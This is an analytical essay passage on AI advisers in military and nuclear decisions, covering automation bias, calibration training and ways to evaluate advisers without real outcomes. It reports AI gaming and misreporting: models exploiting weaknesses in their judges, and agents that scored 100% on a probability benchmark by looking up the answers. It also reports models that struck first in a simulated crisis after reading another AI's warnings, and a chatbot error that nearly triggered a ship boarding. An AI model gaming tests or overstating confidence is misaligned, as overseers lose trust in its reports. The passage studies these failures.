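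Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells CNN's account, which is based on four unnamed sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst didn't notice the error and had AI write up the conclusion in the format of an ordinary intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

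Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have shown this bias, but it is hard to be sure without knowing what evidence the analyst had against the chatbot's answer. The label fits the commanders less well. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report had the usual format, commanders treated it as accurate, and officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report. The commanders may have trusted it as they would any other report. Training them to be suspicious of machines would not have helped if they didn't know a machine was involved.

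Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to ask where their data came from or to tell anyone how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

The case doesn't show how often this happens. CNN's sources said there had been comparable errors before, but nobody has published the number of correct AI-assisted reports, or of false reports that people wrote without AI. Even a very accurate system can raise mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear parts, and a system flags every cargo that does but also 0.1% of those that don't. It will flag about ten cargoes without nuclear parts for every one with them, so a flagged cargo has only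 about a 9% chance of containing them.

People could also check the claim about the cargo. Officials could go back to the intelligence, and a boarding party would have found out for certain. If an adviser says that a disarming strike has a 90% chance of success, officials can and should still check whether it read its sources correctly. But no document contains the right answer, so a wrong estimate may survive a check that would have exposed the error about the ship.

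### Whether the overtrust will last

Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects trust in military AI to change over time. Early in a technology's life, people expect more from it than it can do, and automation bias is the main danger. After disappointments and accidents, their trust may fall too far while the technology continues to improve, a period he calls a trust gap. With enough knowledge and experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

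Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War, when Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well. Distrust of AI could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis if officers ignored a system that correctly identified a warning as false. He also sees some benefit in a small trust gap, because officers who doubt even a good system are less likely to accept a false report of an attack.

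He presents the sequence as a simplified model and accepts that not every technology follows it. His experiment with Kahn doesn't directly support it, because it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people for years. The experiment also found a different order, in which the people with the least background were more wary and overreliance appeared among those who knew a little more.

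Officers have more difficulty learning how far to trust an AI adviser when an operation can't be tested. They can judge an AI that identifies aircraft because they later find out what the aircraft were. They get no such feedback on an estimate for a disarming strike, so their trust in it may rise and fall with the adviser's performance on other tasks, or with news of an accident elsewhere, and never settle at the right level.

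The argument in AI Frontiers that no leader would blindly follow an AI's advice on nuclear war rests partly on political leaders' confidence in themselves. Friedman's results give this reasoning some support, since people that sure of their opinions won't easily give them up. The article also cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

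An adviser can influence a leader's judgment without overruling it. Suppose a leader needs an 80% chance of success to act and would have estimated 60% alone. The adviser says 95%. The leader, who is proud of not believing everything a computer says, settles on 82%. That is enough to give the order, and the leader sincerely regards the decision as their own. AI Frontiers describes how leaders who are short of time tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days, and the Americans had time to reject them. If the first idea a confident leader hears is an adviser's estimate, they may be quick to adopt it.

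The article is probably right that few leaders would openly obey a machine on such a question. But a machine's estimate can still anchor the judgment of leaders who don't obey it, and a confident leader can readily use its advice as cover for their own decision. People can also follow a machine's conclusion without knowing where it came from, as in the case of the Chinese ship.

### Which remedies have evidence

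*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with Tesla cars, airliners and military air defences, and suggests better training, design and procedures. Studying accidents can help identify what to change, but finding out whether a change works requires comparing results with and without it.

Evidence is mixed on whether an adviser can reduce misplaced trust by showing the basis of its estimate. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently, and that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

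So an adviser should give its readers information they can check. If it says "Nobody has tested the sensors against realistic decoys", an official can ask the test office about that. "The estimate reflects a comprehensive analysis of sensor performance" only sounds reassuring. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship by going back to the underlying intelligence, which they could not have done if they had received only the chatbot's reasoning.

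Asking leaders for their own estimate first has better support. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. One method had people decide before they saw the recommendation. Taken together, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing people the recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the methods that reduced it most, and a president can refuse a procedure that annoys them. The aircraft experiments can't add to this evidence, because everyone in them answered before seeing any advice.

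This remedy also keeps the adviser's estimate from anchoring the leader's initial one, since the leader writes that down first. The written estimate then serves as a record. A leader who wrote 85% on Monday and heard 90% from the adviser on Tuesday can't later claim that the machine talked them into the operation. The drawback is that leaders may defend a number they have committed to, and the officials Friedman studied were far too sure of theirs.

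A second adviser that disagrees might also make a leader think again. In 2024 Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin reported three experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask a person for a second opinion, they sometimes followed fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones.

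The second adviser also has to form its opinion separately. In the North Korean experiment, the student gave the same crises to two language models that are now long outdated. Neither struck first in the last crisis when it saw only the indicators. After reading the reliable AI's warnings, GPT-3.5 struck first in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten. A staff that showed one adviser's estimate to another before asking for its opinion could mistake the first adviser's influence for independent agreement.

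Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want military academies to make officers practise challenging AI advice and keep records of the reasoning behind their decisions. The proposals are sensible, but the paper supports them with argument rather than a trial.

The largest effect came from letting people watch the AI fail. In the North Korean experiment, the strike rate was 9% among people who had seen the AI make one obvious mistake during practice and 31% among those who had seen it only succeed. That is a large difference for such a simple remedy, although it comes from a handful of people. The experiment tested the remedy only in a crisis where the AI was wrong. People who had learned to distrust the AI might also have ignored a correct warning, so an exercise for real officers should include some true warnings.

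## Training an adviser when the answers are missing

The remedies for misplaced trust mostly rely on people to make up for an adviser's mistakes. Developers can also try to train an adviser to make fewer mistakes by rewarding it for probabilities that match what happens. This works well on questions with known answers, but an untestable operation has no answer to train on. Developers therefore need a substitute, and every substitute has a weakness.

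### Training with known answers

Developers teach language models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Even a blind guess therefore earns more on average than "I don't know", and a confident guess earns as much as a tentative one.

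In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. If the stated confidence is c, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. These rewards are 0.99 and −0.81 at 90% confidence, and 0.84 and −0.36 at 60%.

To see why this rewards honesty, suppose the answer has a chance a of being right. The expected reward is

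a − [a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²]

The part in square brackets is the expected Brier score. As with a human forecaster, it equals (c − a)² + a(1 − a), so the expected reward simplifies to

a² − (c − a)²

The second term is zero when c equals a and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the real chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an average reward of 0.49 and saying 100% gives 0.40. The first term, a², rises with the chance that the answer is right, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the best answer it can find.

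The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that lacks this second property. It adds the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Under this score, an answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 + ln(0.5), or −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model could learn to give wrong answers to hard questions. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using the Brier score, whose penalty can never exceed 1.

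They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two different paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they grouped the answers by stated confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps.

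| Training | Right answers | Calibration error, same kind of question | Calibration error, six unlike sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 53 points | 40 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% | 37 points | 46 points |
| The same, plus a second model that rates the answers | 63% | 7 points | 24 points |
| Reward reduced by the Brier score | 62% | 3 points | 21 points |

The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on the training subject and barely reduced accuracy. Simply asking the model in the second row to analyse its uncertainty cut its error only from 37 points to 34. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern in three other small models, which were most overconfident when the reward counted only right answers.

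The same method works for forecasts of real events once the events have happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only information from before each event and scored its forecast afterwards. Its Brier score improved by 27% and its calibration error halved. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small model to search for evidence and forecast about 2,100 prediction-market questions. Training cut the model's calibration error by 30% to 40%. It narrowly beat much larger models, and its lead was biggest on questions where the market's forecast was uncertain.

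### When a judge replaces the answer

If there will never be an outcome to check, developers can ask a person or another AI to rate the adviser's statement instead. The reward then no longer depends on a, the chance of being right. Suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 to a firm "90%" and 6 out of 10 to "about 60%" with several caveats, whatever the operation. The model gets the highest reward by saying 90% about every operation, or 60% about every operation if the judge prefers caveats. An adviser that always says 60% would sound wiser, but a leader would learn no more from its number than from a constant 90%.

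Human raters can push a model toward confidence or caution. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and that models trained to predict those ratings pick up the same preference. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), praising caution instead of confident brevity can change the mix of hedged answers and confident mistakes, even when the questions are equally hard.

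*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that AI judges can favour longer answers, react to the order of the options and be misled by a single token (a word or piece of a word). A model that happens to exploit one of these weaknesses gets a higher reward, so training reinforces the behaviour. The paper proposes a judge with calibrated scores, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. This would help with proofs or essays that somebody can eventually check, but calibrating a judge of disarming-strike estimates would require the outcomes of disarming strikes, which developers don't have.

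A panel of experts could instead write down a probability for each operation, and developers could reward the adviser for coming close. The adviser would then learn to predict the panel's estimates, which is an improvement if the panel knows more than the adviser, but it would also learn the panel's mistakes. For example, an adviser trained to match the officials Friedman studied would be rewarded for repeating their overconfidence.

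Judges are more useful for checking an adviser's reasoning. They can consult the documents to see whether the adviser read a test report correctly, or whether it mentioned that nobody had tested the sensors against realistic decoys. Developers can then reward good work on these points without asking judges whether an estimate of 60% sounds right.

### Learning from past first attempts

A surrogate question has a known or knowable answer and stands in for a question whose answer nobody can check. Developers could take surrogate questions from past one-off undertakings, such as first launches of rockets, first uses of weapons and novel engineering projects. They would show the adviser only what people knew beforehand, ask for a probability and score it against what happened. For example, they could give it the designers' calculations for the Castle Bravo test and ask for the chance that the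 yield would exceed 8 megatons. Cases like this resemble an untestable operation because experts had to rely on a model of something nobody had tried.

Nobody seems to have published a training set of this kind. The nearest equivalent comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which automatically turned ordinary news reports into forecasting questions and trained a small model on them. The model matched much larger commercial models, and its better calibration carried over to standard tests on other subjects.

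With historical cases, the model may already know the answer. If it has read that Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, it can get a perfect score by giving that outcome a probability of 100%, and the reward will train it to be certain about first attempts. Chandak and colleagues searched a stored archive of news instead of the live web so that later articles could not reveal the outcome, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in its original training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of AI forecasters, recommends recording when a model's knowledge ends and testing it on questions that were still open during training. Developers who followed this advice would have few first attempts to use, because few new rockets or weapons are tried for the first time each year. They could add more ordinary events, but would face the reference class problem.

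The record also leaves out plans that people cancelled. Suppose engineers plan 200 first attempts and cancel the 100 that worry them most. Of the 100 that go ahead, 80 succeed. Of the 100 they cancelled, only 40 would have succeeded. An adviser trained on the record would learn that first attempts succeed 80% of the time, but the success rate for all 200 would have been 60%. Leaders ask for advice before engineers have cancelled the plans that worry them, so the adviser's estimates would be about 20 points too high on average. If governments kept some failures secret, the recorded success rate would be even higher.

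### Simulated worlds with known odds

Trainers can avoid both problems by inventing the cases. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write nearly 15,000 short scenarios, such as a sports competition in which one player usually wins but loses a single match. For each scenario, the model then wrote a program that described how hidden factors, such as a player's strength, produce the results. Running the program gave the probability of every possible answer to questions such as how strong the player is. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to reproduce those probabilities.

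A model trained only on sport also gave better estimates in medical scenarios. On a standard exam covering many subjects, training on all the scenarios cut one model's calibration error from 28 points to 11. Training it on just the average of each set of probabilities left the error at 22 points, so the model seems to have benefited from seeing how uncertain each answer was. But the probabilities are only as good as the programs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a program may fail to capture its scenario.

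These scenarios describe their invented worlds accurately, but an adviser on an untestable operation will often have to work from a faulty simulation. A trainer could prepare the adviser by creating a world in which the enemy has 40 decoys, giving it a simulation with only 10, and scoring its answer against the true odds. After thousands of simulations with different hidden faults, the adviser might learn which signs tend to accompany a bad simulation, such as intelligence from a single source, and how far to lower its estimate when it sees them.

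However, the trainer has to decide how often the simulations are faulty. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a faulty simulation, with even odds of success in that case, lowered an estimate of 98% to 88.4%. If the trainer makes 20% of the simulations faulty, the adviser scores best by answering 88.4%, but if the trainer makes 40% of them faulty, it scores best by answering 78.8%. Only the trainer's choice has changed, but a leader who hears "79%" may think the figure comes from evidence about the operation. The trainer could at least base the choice on how often real simulations have needed correcting after a first trial.

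A trainer can also only include faults that somebody has thought of. If the designers of Castle Bravo had built the training worlds, they would have left out the lithium-7 reactions that were missing from their own model.

### Rewards for coherence

Coherence doesn't depend on outcomes, so developers can reward it even for operations that never happen. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at prices set by a model's probabilities, and suggests using the result as a training reward. A computer can calculate this reward exactly, so the model can't raise it by sounding convincing to a judge.

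Some evidence links coherence to accuracy. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that when a model was persistently incoherent about a question, its answer was more likely to be wrong. In a preliminary experiment, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) used a tiny model to examine solutions written by GPT-5, some of them deliberately deceptive. The tiny model was fooled when it rated the solutions directly, but the honest solutions did better on a measure of how well the solutions fitted together.

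But a model can also become coherent by changing the wrong number. The adviser in the earlier example gave an 80% chance of finding every enemy launcher and an 85% chance of finding and destroying them all. It could fix the contradiction by lowering the second number to 70% or by raising the first to 90%, and either change would earn the same coherence reward. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which trains models on labels chosen partly because they predict one another, has to add logical rules to rule out degenerate solutions, such as giving every question the same label. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) concludes that coherence can't replace other rewards.

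Coherence is more useful when some of the numbers are already well supported. If trials have taught the adviser that the chance of finding every launcher is about 80%, it has to resolve the contradiction by lowering its estimate for the strike to 80% or less, not by raising the estimate for finding the launchers. A reward for coherence can therefore use evidence about a question that people can check to constrain the adviser's answer to one that they can't.

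### Predicting component tests before they happen

Militaries run new tests of radars, interceptors and software all the time. Developers could ask the adviser for a probability before each test and score that forecast as soon as the result arrives. Because the adviser answers before the test, its training data can't contain the result.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with biology experiments in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built 96,000 questions from published data, such as whether a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and predicts one that the researchers have hidden. They arranged for half the hypotheses to be true, so a model that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25.

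Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested in July, did no better than that, scoring 0.277 and 0.288. They often gave the more likely hypotheses higher probabilities than the less likely ones, but their probabilities were generally too low. A smaller open model scored 0.193 after training with a Brier reward. Adjusting Claude's probabilities to fit known outcomes improved its score to 0.200, which suggests that much of the larger models' error was in the scale of their probabilities. Before training, the small model's probabilities moved about eight times as much after each new result as they should have, and afterwards they moved by nearly the right amount. An adviser needs this skill to avoid becoming overconfident after one more successful test.

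Predicting single tests, however, doesn't teach an adviser how the parts fail together. In the earlier example of four interceptors, an adviser that assumes independent failures would give the defence a 97% chance of working, while one that allows for a shared fault would give it 84%. Both predict a 60% chance of a hit in every single-interceptor test, so they earn the same reward. Developers could tell the two apart by scoring predictions of joint results, such as whether two interceptors fired together will both miss, but the American long-range defence has had only one test of interceptors fired together.

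### Whether calibration carries over to unlike questions

All these substitutes assume that an adviser that learns calibration on checkable questions will stay calibrated on questions nobody can check. Researchers can't measure this directly, but they can train a model on one subject and test its calibration on another.

Damani and colleagues' results are encouraging up to a point. Their trained model had about half the untrained model's calibration error on the six test sets (covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense) that were unlike its training data. But they say this error is often high outside the training subject.

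Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, got a worse result with a similar reward. They trained a model on trivia and general-knowledge questions, but its calibration on school mathematics was no better than before training. In another method, they had the model answer each training question several times, measured how much its answers varied in meaning, and used questions with known answers to convert that variation into a probability of error. A model trained to state this probability was far better calibrated on mathematics.

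| Training | Error on the training subject | Error on unlike questions, untrained | Error on unlike questions, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions, Brier penalty (Damani and colleagues) | 3 points | 40 points | 21 points |
| Mathematics, Brier penalty (Damani and colleagues) | 10 points | 45 points | 25 points |
| Trivia, Brier reward (Jenane and colleagues) | 16 points | 32 points | 33 points |
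| Trivia, variation between answers (Jenane and colleagues) | 7 points | 32 points | 3 points |

The last row is the most impressive, but it comes from one model and one new subject. The method also fails if the model makes the same false assumption every time, as does the earlier test that compared a model's wording with its repeated answers.

Other studies also disagree about whether confidence learned on one subject carries over to another. *CALIBER* (2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) report that confidence learned on mathematics carries over to factual questions, but *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on trivia answers known to be right or wrong beat other methods on trivia but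 lost its advantage on biomedical questions.

The biology experiment helps to explain the disagreement because Igoe and colleagues measured calibration separately from the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. They trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Depending on the field, the model got between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that it would have gained from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. It had learned how confident to be in general, but not which hypotheses in the new field deserved confidence. Igoe and colleagues suggest that calibration may have carried over because, in every field, half the hypotheses were true.

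Real subjects rarely share the same success rate. Suppose a model gets 40% of trivia questions right and learns to state a confidence of around 40%. If it does the same in school mathematics, where it gets 90% right, its stated confidence will be far too low. Something like this may have happened to the Brier-trained model of Jenane and colleagues, which got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics although its calibration didn't improve.

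The difficulty of the problems used to fit a correction also matters. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a correction fitted to easier mathematics problems also helped on harder ones, while one fitted to harder problems generally made calibration worse on easier ones. We would expect this if models are more overconfident on harder questions. If a model is overconfident by 10 points on easy problems and 30 points on hard ones, the correction learned on easy problems removes a third of the error on hard ones, but the correction learned on hard problems leaves the model underconfident by 20 points on easy ones.

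An untestable operation is probably harder to judge than the questions an adviser trains on, so training is likely to reduce the adviser's overconfidence, but not by enough. If the remaining error were the 21 points that Damani and colleagues found, all of it overconfidence, a stated "90%" would mean about 70%. The biology results also suggest that an adviser could learn to be suitably modest about untestable operations in general without being able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

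### Whether a stated confidence is only more text

Some critics think training of this kind can't work, because a language model's stated confidence is just more text it generates. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model has learned "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". In their view, developers have to impose calibration from outside.

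Some models behave like this. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of questions. Each model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, although some got only a quarter of the questions right. The larger models were better calibrated only because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all eleven expressed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age, and for five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether the judgement was right.

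The best evidence against the objection comes from experiments on a model's internal activity. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. They found a signal of confidence in the model's activity immediately after the answer, before it had received any request for a rating. When they replaced this activity with activity from a question on which the model's confidence had been low, its confidence rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activity between two questions on which the model's confidence was equal did not have this effect.

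The probabilities the model had given to the words of its answer explained only 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, while the internal signal explained 38%. So the stated confidence partly reflects an assessment of the answer that the model has already made, rather than only how probable its wording was.

A model can have such a signal and still fail to express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a small version of Gemma whose internal activity helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although its stated confidence is close to useless. This would explain why stated confidence is informative in some models but not in others. It also suggests why training helps. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model rewarded only for right answers stated confidence that was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.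 With the Brier penalty, the stated confidence was clearly better than chance.

A human expert's "60%" is only words too, and people judge it by whether such estimates match events. Vandeventer and colleagues are right that calibration has to come from outside, and scoring against outcomes can provide it. They would prefer to train models directly on a field's numerical records, but that would not help with a disarming strike, because there are no records of past attempts.

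The internal signal cannot make up for missing evidence, and this limit matters more for an untestable operation. In these experiments, the signal helped to show whether a model had answered a question correctly, usually by recalling a fact. But whether a missile defence will work depends partly on how many decoys the enemy has built. If the model has received no evidence about the decoys, nothing inside it could reveal their number, however well it has learned to report its doubts.

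## Evaluating an adviser without outcomes

An examiner who can't compare an adviser's estimate for a disarming strike with a real outcome can still check whether its estimates contradict one another, whether they are accurate in invented worlds with known odds, and whether they change when, and only when, the evidence does. The examiner can also compare the adviser with other forecasters. Most failures reveal a specific fault, but a pass is usually weaker evidence that the adviser is good than it seems.

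### Contradictions between estimates

Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance that a defence will work and a 25% chance that it won't. These numbers are incoherent, so a bettor can profit by selling the adviser two tickets, one for 90 cents that pays $1 if the defence works and one for 25 cents that pays $1 if it fails. The bettor collects $1.15 and pays out $1 whether or not the defence works, so the adviser loses 15 cents on each pair of tickets.

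*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) introduces ten checks of this kind. The simplest are that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, that two wordings of one question must get the same answer, and that an event must be at least as likely as any event that guarantees it. The rest concern "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. One of these applies to the invented missile defence. The adviser gave a 60% chance that the sensors can cope, a 90% chance of success if they can and a 20% chance if they can't. Those numbers imply a 62% chance of success overall, so the adviser would fail the check if it then said 75%.

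Language models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so Paleka and colleagues measure how large each contradiction is. Their arbitrage metric treats the forecasts as prices in an automated betting market and calculates the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If a model gives probability p to a statement and q to its negation, the profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a value of about 0.01, the level at which a model fails the check. Forecasts of 90% and 25% give 0.04, which is less than the 15 cents above because prices in this market move against the trader. The formula penalizes extreme forecasts more. Forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.06, although their total misses 100% by ten points, the same as for 50% and 60%.

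The frequentist metric is based on an imaginary forecaster that runs its own model of the world many times and reports how often each event happens. Chance would make this forecaster's answers slightly inconsistent, and the metric gives the size of a real model's inconsistencies as a multiple of that typical error.

To see whether consistent models are also accurate, the researchers tested about a dozen forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions that had since resolved. They correlated the forecasters' contradictions with their Brier scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose together perfectly.

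| Check (arbitrage metric) | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" equals "A" times "B if A" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A statement and its negation add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Performance on the conditional check correlated strongly with accuracy, but on news questions, models that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models do better on tasks in general. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. These correlations compare one model with another, so they don't show that a model's most consistent estimates are its most accurate.

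Consistency can also stop indicating accuracy once someone aims for it. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini's contradictory forecasts with consistent ones, the new forecasts did better on the targeted check, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy. An examiner should therefore give less weight to an adviser's consistency if its developers rewarded it for being consistent.

An adviser that answers 50% to every question is useless, yet it passes seven of the ten checks, including negation. Extreme answers can also hide contradictions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) compared a small open model's confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. The second step alone must be at least as easy as the whole question, so the model's confidence in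 it should be no lower. When the paper measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, the model broke this rule 31% of the time. Its stated confidence broke the rule only 4.9% of the time, mainly because it was nearly always close to 100%.

Some contradictions are only random variation, which an examiner can estimate by asking every question twice. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration* with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what the variation between repeats would explain. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the total was off by 12 points when the model stated a probability and by 29 when the researchers read the probability of "yes" directly from its output. So the examiner should test the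 adviser in the form the leader will use.

An estimate can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, an adviser that doesn't know about the neighbour's decoys could give the defence a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, and answer every related question consistently with those numbers.

### Invented worlds with known odds

The examiner can test accuracy by inventing problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three imaginary worlds. A model reads a short memo and, depending on the world, estimates the chance that a journal will accept a paper, that a company will default on its debts, or that an AI worker has leaked a secret.

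The leak shows how they obtain exact odds. The worker files each report under a name containing 16 random letters. Half the time, it secretly replaces one of these with a letter that it is supposed to keep confidential. The memo gives the file name but only narrows the secret down to a range of m letters. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter in the crucial position must fall within that range. If it didn't, the letter falls there by chance with probability m/26. When the letter is in the range, the chance of a leak is therefore

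1/(1 + m/26) = 26/(26 + m)

This is 76% for a range of eight letters, 87% for four and 96% if the memo gives the exact letter. The memo doesn't identify the crucial position, so models have to infer it from earlier memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues score each answer by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability. If the truth is p and the model says q, the penalty is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

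The penalty is zero only when q equals p. It is about 0.2 when the adviser says 79% and the true probability is 50%. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't depend on which outcome occurred, so a lucky guess gets no credit.

Sixteen models each received 25 solved examples from each world. GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest average penalty on journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. When the number rose from zero to 50 in the journal world, Jev's penalty fell from 0.248 to 0.203, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's increase is about the same as going from saying 79% to saying 87% when the true probability is 50%. An adviser could also become less accurate as its staff gives it more test reports.

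Evaluators who know the true odds can also detect cheating. The researchers gave some AI agents the answers to the test and told them to maximise their score. Many of the programs these agents wrote scored 100% by looking up the answers. No honest method could have scored 100%, because the memos left out facts that affected the outcome. Judged against the true odds, the agents' decisions were on average worse than the best possible from the memos.

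An adviser that states the true probabilities could still fail a calibration test that has too few questions. Dai and colleagues treated the true probabilities as a model's answers and measured their calibration within many subgroups. They found some error at every sample size they tried, purely by chance.

If an adviser does badly in these worlds, it can't reliably turn evidence into probabilities even when the evidence supports an exact answer. If it does well, it has shown that it can learn a world's rules from examples of that world, but no leader can supply 25 solved examples of disarming strikes.

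### The same facts in different words

People who ask an adviser about an operation often want a particular answer. A supporter of the missile defence might write that its interceptors hit in 12 of 20 tests, while an opponent might write that they missed in 8 of 20. Both describe the same results, so the adviser should give both people the same estimate.

An examiner can have a supporter, an opponent and a neutral official describe the operation from one agreed list of facts. Each description must include every fact, because if the supporter leaves out a failed test, the adviser has a good reason to raise its estimate. Suppose the adviser gives the defence a 74% chance of success after reading the supporter's version, 51% after the opponent's and 62% after the neutral one. The same evidence can't justify all three estimates, so at least two are wrong. The examiner should also give the adviser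 the neutral version several times. If those estimates range only from 59% to 65%, the 23-point gap between supporter and opponent clearly comes from the wording.

In a similar test, an examiner could change only details that don't affect the true probability and count any change in the estimate as an error. Every memo in ProbabilityBench has eight such details, including the month of submission. Deciding which details are irrelevant takes more care with a real operation, because the date of a test report might show that the report concerns an older interceptor.

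Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. The open model that Matta and colleagues studied changed its confidence by 16 points on average between two wordings of the same factual question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that much stronger models are steadier but still not fully reliable. It uses 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

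Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent questions, it gets all four right only 89% of the time. The exam also exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions, because the researchers chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which may matter little to an adviser that reads documents. But a leader usually asks about an operation once, with one wording, so the adviser's consistency matters as well as its average accuracy.

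An adviser that gives 62% for every operation would pass all of these tests. The examiner therefore also needs a test in which the estimate should change.

### Planting a flaw

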